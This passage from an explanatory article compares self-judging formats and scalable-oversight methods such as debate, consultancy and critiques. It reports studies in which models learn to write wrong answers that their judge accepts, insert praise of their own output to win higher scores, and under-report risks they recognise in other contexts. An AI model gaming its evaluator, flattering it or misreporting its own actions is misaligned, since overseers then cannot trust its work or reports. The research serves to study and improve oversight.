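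The model's replies also more than doubled in length, which may have helped it win comparisons. In a small test, human judges agreed with GPT-4 that the model had improved, but those judges were the researchers. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were smaller. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes such methods as performing poorly in mathematics, and proposes having the model judge each step of a solution instead.

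The wording of the scale strongly affected accuracy. Before any training on how to judge, the model ordered pairs correctly 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt, but 26.6% of the time with a prompt that described five levels of quality and asked it to choose one. Random ordering would be correct half the time, so the second prompt probably produced many ties.

#### Comparing judgments

If self-reward improves a model's replies faster than its judging, its judgments may stop being useful. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to train both skills in Llama 3 8B. The model scores its replies one at a time, 11 times each. It then compares two of its judgments of the same reply and decides which applied the scoring criteria more accurately. Training makes the model more likely to produce the winning judgments.

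After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. A version without the training in judging reached 35.5%. To stop replies from growing longer, both versions chose the shortest reply among those with scores close to the top.

Comparing judgments also made the judge more lenient. When two judgments gave different scores, the model picked the one with the higher score 63% of the time after the first round and 98% after the second. Over the two rounds of judge training, its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The judge scored replies from the original model each time, so better replies can't explain the rise.

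This left less room at the top of the scale to separate good replies from better ones. The judge partly compensated by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole numbers. In the last two rounds, the researchers trained only the replies. They suggest that a finer scale or comparing replies directly might work better.

#### Comparisons with written criteria

Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learned partly from comparing its own replies on tasks without an automatic check, such as creative writing. It ranked the replies by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. The general criteria covered clarity, conversation and objectivity, and human writers added others for particular kinds of request.

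Two stricter rules targeted flattery of the user or the critic. A reply could not begin by praising the user or the question, and it could not explain why it was a good reply. The second rule addresses a problem described in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which warns that a model can learn to insert praise of its own output because this raises the judge's scores. But Kimi K2's criteria also penalised hedging, which could lead the critic to favour confident replies even when the right answer was uncertain. Confidence, a distractor feature, would then be part of the written standard.

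Moonshot also kept training the critic on tasks with checkable answers, so that its judgments would improve as the replies did. Kimi K2's overall performance doesn't show how well this worked, because the model also learned from automatic tests and many other sources.

The same project judged outputs one at a time to select training examples of a model using software tools. A judge checked each attempt against a rubric and kept only those that met the criteria, since choosing examples to imitate requires a pass mark.

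Other recent methods combine the formats more closely. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026), the judge reads two answers together with a weighted rubric and scores each from 0 to 10. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge marks whether each answer passes each criterion, says which answer is better on it, and then chooses an overall winner. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares answers to find new criteria, then checks each answer against all of them. For example, if only one of two replies about the noisy neighbour mentions what to do if talking fails, comparing them might reveal this, and it could be added to the checklist.

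### Whether the gains last

Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds of self-reward after the initial training, so their results don't show what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts for longer or on harder tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model well past the point where its accuracy stopped improving. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy eventually fell sharply, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that its evaluator would accept. Supplying the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this.

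*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that a judge can become unreliable even sooner. The open model Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics questions without writing out its reasoning, then judged whether each answer was correct. Training made it more likely to give the kinds of answers it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were correct, the same as before.

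Zhou uses a simple equation to show when this kind of failure is possible:

share accepted − share correct = (share wrong × rate of accepting wrong answers) − (share correct × rate of rejecting correct answers)

The judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so by up to 80 points if 80% are wrong. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it was right about 84% of the time before training, and the judge overstated its accuracy by about 9 points afterward. Self-reward is therefore most dangerous on tasks where the model gets the most answers wrong.

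The misleading answers also fooled other judges. After one round of training, a Llama model accepted 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma model accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even a panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree accepted 55%. When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the known solution instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's approval wasn't inflated.

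The most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review, which cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. Asking it to recalculate while it assessed the answer had left the rate at 72%, apparently because the answer under review influenced the calculation. Like comparative judging, the remedy gives the judge a second answer for comparison, but that answer must be independent to be useful.

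With this remedy, a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. That was rare here because the judge could solve about 93% of the problems on which the original answer was wrong. The method would help less on problems the judge can't solve, and it is hard to apply to essays or advice, which have no single correct answer.

Neither experiment tested a judge that compares answers, so they don't show which format drifts faster. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for self-reward where the reward is the probability that a model assigns to its own text. Those guarantees don't show that a model's written judgments will remain accurate.

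### How training converts one format into the other

A judgment often changes format before the model learns from it. In Constitutional AI, a preference model trained on comparisons produces scores. Yuan and colleagues turn scores into comparisons by pairing the best reply with the worst. The format the judge uses can therefore have different weaknesses from the one the model learns from.

#### Comparisons into scores

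Lin and colleagues train their reward model by minimising the following loss for each pair:

loss = ln(1 + e^(worse reply's score − better reply's score))

If the better reply scores 2 and the worse one scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, it is 1.31, so training raises the better reply's score and lowers the worse one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

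Once trained, the preference model can score one reply at a time, but it keeps the limitations of the comparisons it was trained on. A high score doesn't mean that a reply is good enough, because the loss doesn't set a threshold for acceptable quality. If the original judge favoured confident replies in close comparisons, the preference model will tend to give confident replies higher scores.

#### Scores into comparisons

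Group-normalised reinforcement learning makes the opposite conversion, turning individual scores into relative ones. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. A positive signal makes an answer more likely in future, and a negative one less likely. This table uses the version in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

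| Scores of four answers | Training signals |
|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9, 8 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 10, 10, 10, 9 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 9, 9, 9, 1 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the average is 8.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each 9 gets a signal of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58, and the 8 gets −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. The next three rows give the same signals, although their scores mean very different things.

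Some methods skip the division. Wu and colleagues describe one that subtracts the average score of the other answers, so the 8 in the first row becomes −1 and the 1 in the third row becomes −8. Kimi K2's training also subtracted the group's average without dividing. These methods preserve the size of the gaps between scores but still ignore their overall level.

#### Leniency

Adding one point to every answer's score changes nothing, as the first two rows show. The same model wrote all four answers, so a constant preference for its own work also cancels out. But if leniency pushes all four scores to the maximum, the model learns nothing from them.

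Leniency is more harmful when a judge favors some answers over others. Suppose three plain, correct answers deserve a 6, and a polished wrong answer deserves a 5 but gets 2 extra points for its style. The scores are 6, 6, 6 and 7, and the signals are −0.58 for each correct answer and +1.73 for the wrong one.

The absolute level of a model's scores matters when the model is rewarded for its judging. DeepSeekMath-V2 and V1-PairRL compare those scores with known marks, so a judge that scores every output too high by the same amount still loses reward.

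#### Bunched scores

If four answers in a group all score 9, the scores give no signal, even if a more careful judge would have found one answer better. Averaging repeated scores can reveal small differences, as can the probability-weighted averages that Lee and colleagues used. With a rubric, another option is to change the criteria. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) looks for criteria that apply to nearly every attempt, which can't separate good attempts from bad ones, and replaces them with sharper versions.

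Forcing a judge to choose a winner always produces a training signal, but the signal can be useless. *Qwen-AgentWorld* trains a model to predict how a computer system will respond to an action. When a judge was asked to pick the real response over a prediction that was almost identical to it, the reward was unreliable whichever one it chose. A tie between outputs scored separately wastes the example, but a forced choice can teach the model something arbitrary. Recording a 50% probability instead avoids naming a winner or implying a difference when there is none.

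#### When every answer is bad

The scores 2, 2, 2 and 1 give the same signals as 9, 9, 9 and 8, so training encourages three bad answers because a fourth was worse. If all four replies about the noisy neighbour recommend some form of revenge, the model learns to prefer the milder forms. This may be an improvement, but the signal doesn't show that a good reply would avoid revenge altogether.

Wu and colleagues deliberately use such differences to train agents that fix software bugs. If every attempt fails the automatic tests, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing, even if it found the right file in one attempt and never looked for it in another. They therefore have the model compare its failed attempts on whether it searched in the right place, gathered evidence and made sensible changes. They turn the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, ignore attempts close to the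 average, and give the rest a bonus or penalty of up to 0.15. A successful attempt scores 1, so it always scores higher than a failed one in the same group.

The method raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 32.1% to 34.7% for Qwen3-14B and from 34.4% to 35.5% for Qwen3-32B. Random bonuses of the same size didn't produce these gains, so the comparisons seem to contain useful information. However, the gains are small, and the reported margins come from testing each trained model three times, not from repeating the training. The judge also saw a correct fix for each bug, so it didn't rely only on its own opinion.

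Even a small bonus can have a large effect after normalisation. If four failed attempts score 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15, the best one gets a signal of +1.41. If one of the attempts scoring 0 had passed the tests and scored 1 instead, the attempt scoring 0.15 would get −0.22. Whether training encourages a failed attempt therefore depends on whether another attempt succeeded.

For tasks where partial progress has little value, a developer could use only groups that contain at least one acceptable answer. V1-PairRL similarly requires every pair to include a correct solution. But a person or a test must first determine which answers are acceptable.

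## Which format helps people oversee AI

A person who has to decide which answers are acceptable may not be able to check them without help. Methods for supervising AI work in this situation are called scalable oversight, and one possible source of help is the model's judgment of its own work.

Suppose the treasurer of a small charity asks a model to prepare the annual accounts from 2,000 receipts. The treasurer can't redo the work, and a verdict from the model such as "8 out of 10" or "version A is better" does little to help them check it. They need a reason they can verify, such as "the March rent appears twice", and a signal of when to step in. The model's mistakes should also differ from the treasurer's, or both will approve the same errors.

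### What each format offers an overseer

An AI can give reasons for its judgment in either format. If it judges one set of financial accounts, it can list the faults it finds for a treasurer to check. If it compares two sets, it can also point out where they differ, but those differences won't reveal a mistake that appears in both.

With a calibrated probability that the accounts are correct, the treasurer can decide when to step in, as in the threshold rule. Even a clear win in a comparison isn't enough for that decision, because both versions may be wrong.

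Neither format guarantees that the model and the treasurer make different mistakes. Suppose the model accepts 38% of faulty accounts and the treasurer accepts 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept about 11% of faulty accounts (0.38 × 0.30). If the treasurer accepts only faulty accounts that the model also accepts, both accept 30%, and the model's check catches none of the accounts the treasurer wrongly accepts.

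The treasurer can also make mistakes while checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. For example, if these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim gets through one check at most 30% of the time. Three checks with unrelated errors would let through at most 0.3³ = 2.7% of false claims. But if the treasurer misunderstands an accounting rule, they may make the same mistake in every check, much like a model with residual bias.

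### Debate and consultancy

Many experiments on oversight give the judge arguments instead of scores. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. In consultancy, a single system argues for one answer, and the judge decides whether to believe it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges couldn't read. The debaters and consultants could read them, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and a 900-word limit, so neither method gave the judge more text. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

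When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. A persuasive consultant can mislead the judge because it has no equally persuasive opponent to challenge it, as a debater does.

Later studies tested people on real-world topics. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people and used unfamiliar topics in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows accuracy before and after the arguments. For the story questions, "before" is the accuracy of judges who had no help.

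| Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, stories (Khan and colleagues) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Language models, stories (Khan and colleagues) | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| People, COVID-19 (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| People, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |

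People did better after debate in all three studies, but the newest result needs some caution. The debate group started below 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, so it would probably have improved somewhat even if people had just guessed again. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in another group, which read debates before discussing them, though the discussion itself added nothing. This rise suggests a real benefit, although it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

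Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Experiments that use weak models as stand-ins for people may therefore lead to wrong conclusions about people.

In debates, the judge's confidence also helped show when to trust the verdict. Khan and colleagues found that human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. Confidence was a weaker signal in the newer study, where keeping only verdicts with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. In the COVID-19 study, consultancy tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

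#### A baseline that is easy to beat

The researchers in these experiments assigned the consultant the wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time. Real assistants usually give the answer they consider best. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this more realistic case, called open consultancy, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a study with nine tasks and AI judges. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the consultant, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time.

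The judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, they caught many more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. Suppose a system is right on 84 of 100 questions, with these invented acceptance rates:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Mistakes caught | Verdicts that are right |
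|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 90% of 84 | 90% of 16 | 1.6 | 77.2 |
| Open debate | 80% of 84 | 50% of 16 | 8.0 | 75.2 |

In this example, debate catches five times as many mistakes, but the judge is right slightly less often overall. An overseer who most wants to avoid approving a bad answer might still prefer debate. In the actual experiments, open debate had no clear advantage in overall accuracy. Ordinary debate, with assigned answers, also had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly when no information was hidden from the judge.

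A single unreliable assistant can also help people. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with such an assistant did substantially better than either the people or the assistant alone. So the poor results for consultancy don't mean that hearing from a single model is always harmful.

The benefit of debate doesn't necessarily come from the exchange of replies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that one earlier study found that its strongest baseline was double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and the advocates don't respond to each other.

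### One answer and a critic

A debate can also concern a single answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered a programming problem or visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, decided whether the answer was right and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. This is isolated judging with a second opinion, and the researchers compared it with open consultancy, which had no critic.

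The critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that here weights correct and wrong answers equally, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a strong and a weak model. In those three, the share of wrong answers that the judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. When GPT-OSS-20B judged correctly without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest testing whether a critic is more accurate than the judge, and whether the judge still does its own checking, before relying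 on the critic.

A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals changed few verdicts. An overseer may therefore need only an answer and one independent critique of it, which requires far fewer resources than a full debate.

Critics can also keep a judge from being fooled during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the model also learned to criticise solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

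Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the rewards, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Its larger benefit was keeping accuracy near the peak, because developers who can't measure accuracy wouldn't know when to stop training before it fell.

The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle fault.

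### Opposed advocates and a model's own samples

The evidence on debate applies only partly to a model that compares its own attempts. In a standard debate, exactly one of the two answers is right, while two attempts by the same model may both be wrong. Debaters also look for each other's mistakes, and two attempts written separately contain no such criticism.

The judge also has different information. In the story experiments, judges couldn't read the text, but the arguments quoted from it. A model that compares its own attempts usually has all the information it had when it wrote them. The closest test in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debater and judge and hid nothing from the judge. The model was less accurate when it judged a debate than when it answered directly. However, that experiment forced one copy of the model to defend a wrong answer, which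 doesn't happen when a model compares its own attempts.

Discussion between copies of a model can spread errors. Carro and colleagues gave panels of seven AI judges conflicting beliefs, had them read a debate, and then let them discuss it. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed several models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. An overseer who wants a second opinion therefore has reason to ask a different model.

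### Critiques as help for people

A critique gives an overseer something specific to check. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries that answered a question about a longer text. People looked for faults in each summary, either unaided or with eight critiques from the model that had written some of the summaries.

People found about 50% more faults with the critiques. They found at least one fault in 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

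Extra criticisms aren't always valid, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate fault. Assisted readers found the planted fault 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted readers. The share of valid criticisms was almost unchanged, at 71% with help and 73% without. Even assisted readers missed most of the planted faults, so a lack of criticism is weak evidence that a summary is sound.

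The researchers had first tried helping people compare answers, but found that task harder to work with. They didn't test the two kinds of help against each other, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. Elasky and colleagues cite later work by McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which AI critiques also helped people find faults in code, though the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

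#### Faults that a model detects but doesn't mention

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without explaining why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to the same question and choosing between them in two ways:

1. The model estimated the chance that each answer contained a fault, and the system chose the answer with the lower chance.
2. The model wrote a critique of each answer, and people judged how serious the criticism was. The system chose the answer with the less serious fault.

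If the first method chooses better answers, the model has probably detected problems that its critiques leave out. The first method did better on summaries, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. It also did better on a type of logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Part of the gap for summaries may exist because the model recognises a careless writer's style without noticing any particular fault.

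Those models date from 2022, but newer ones can also fail to report a problem they can recognise. Khullar and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of its own disclosure of a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 in the original one. It therefore makes sense to ask for both a score and a critique in a new conversation. A low score could still be a reason for a person to look more closely, even without a convincing criticism.

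#### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is hard to assess, another critique might help. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions. At the first level, a person compared two answers and then gave their own. At the next level, another person saw the same two answers and two critiques of them, then also gave an answer.

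On mathematics questions from Chinese secondary schools, people were right 66.3% of the time when they answered alone, 82.5% after comparing two answers, and 90.6% after also comparing two critiques. Some of this gain came from the extra work. A majority vote of five people who answered alone took about as much effort as the comparison of critiques, and it was right 81.8% of the time. On an English test, a vote among people who compared answers was right 60.8% of the time, almost the same as the 60.9% for people who compared critiques.

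The researchers then chose harder questions, on which the AI did better than the people. The table shows the results for mathematics with the open model Qwen2.5-72B.

| What people saw | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 43.8% |
| Two of the model's answers | 68.8% |
| Its answers and critiques | 70.3% |
| A further level of critiques | 65.6% |

The model's own answers were right 63.3% of the time, so people who compared two of them did better than either people or the model alone. The later levels added little. If this test had 64 questions, like the earlier ones, the rise from 68.8% to 70.3% is one more correct answer. Every critique in the study compared a pair of answers, so the results don't show whether people would have done worse with critiques of single answers.

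The AI models did much worse when they compared the answers themselves. On difficult questions where one answer was right and the other wrong, Gemma 2 9B gave the right answer 42% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 56%. When both answers were wrong, the instructions allowed the models to reject both, but they gave the correct answer only 14% and 1% of the time, respectively. Giving the correct answer is harder than noticing that both are wrong, so the models may have noticed a problem more often than these figures show.

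### Combining the formats

An overseer can use comparison to choose the best attempt and isolated judging to decide whether a person should see it:

1. The model makes several attempts at each question.
2. It compares them and picks a winner.
3. In a fresh context, it judges the winner alone and accepts or rejects it.
4. The system submits the accepted answers and refers the rest to a person.

Suppose a system makes several attempts at each of 100 questions, and 70 of the questions have at least one correct attempt. If the system compares attempts and picks a correct one for 63 of those 70, then without a further check it submits 63 right answers and 37 wrong ones. Of the wrong answers, 30 come from questions with no correct attempt, and 7 from questions where the system picked a wrong attempt over a correct one.

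Now suppose the isolated check accepts 96% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones, roughly the rates Zhou and colleagues measured for programs. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, since no experiment has tested this exact combination.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of the comparison | 63 | 37 | 100 |
| Accepted by the check | 60.5 | 14.1 | 74.5 |
| Referred to a person | 2.5 | 22.9 | 25.5 |

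The totals in the last two rows are each off by 0.1 because of rounding. The system accepts about 75 answers, 81% of which are right, and refers 25 to a person. Comparison alone was right 63% of the time, so the check makes the accepted answers considerably more reliable. About nine in ten of the referred answers are wrong, so the person's effort goes mostly to answers that need correcting.

The total depends on how many of the referred questions that person answers correctly. If they get 80% right, the total is about 81 correct answers out of 100, and if they get half right, it is about 73. For about 4 of the referred questions, a correct attempt lost the comparison, so showing the person the losing attempts might help. For about 19 others, they would have to find a new answer.

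The real gain is probably smaller, because the wrong answers that win comparisons tend to be the most convincing. The same model makes both judgments, so whatever misled it in the comparison may mislead it again in the check. The 38% rate also comes from problems the model could sometimes solve, while most of the wrong answers that win comparisons here come from problems it failed on every attempt.

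| Share of wrong winners that the check accepts | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 75 | 81% |
| 60% | 83 | 73% |
| 96% | 96 | 63% |

In the last row, the check accepts right and wrong winners equally often, so it is useless. Developers should measure the check's error rate on answers that have won a comparison, not on a random sample. A different judge or an outside test may also help.

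### Work that people can't check

The choice of format matters most when no person can fully check the work, such as when a model proposes two chemical plant designs that are too complex for any engineer to verify.

The best argument for comparison is that people may still be able to compare two outputs accurately when they can't judge either one on its own. Engineers who can't estimate either design's chance of an explosion might still see that only one has a backup cooling system. Wen and colleagues make a similar argument, citing research in which people often did better at comparing things than at rating them separately. The debate results offer some further support, since judges in the story experiments were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

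That trend was much weaker when Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in 2024. Comparison may also work less well where answers are hard to verify. On 82 questions from a broad academic test, Zhou and colleagues' comparison-based system seemed to improve results mainly in subjects with objectively checkable answers and made them worse in subjective ones. None of these experiments involved AI work far beyond human ability.

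Supporters of isolated judging argue that only an absolute standard can establish that every option is unacceptable. But such a standard is useful only if someone can apply it. Engineers can't certify a design as safe if they can't verify it, and a model's stated 99% chance of safety has little value if nobody can test how well calibrated the model is on similar work.

Adding a third option, to build neither plant, would let a comparison reject both designs. But using that option well, like using any reference output well, requires an absolute judgment, in this case about whether each plant's benefits outweigh its risks.
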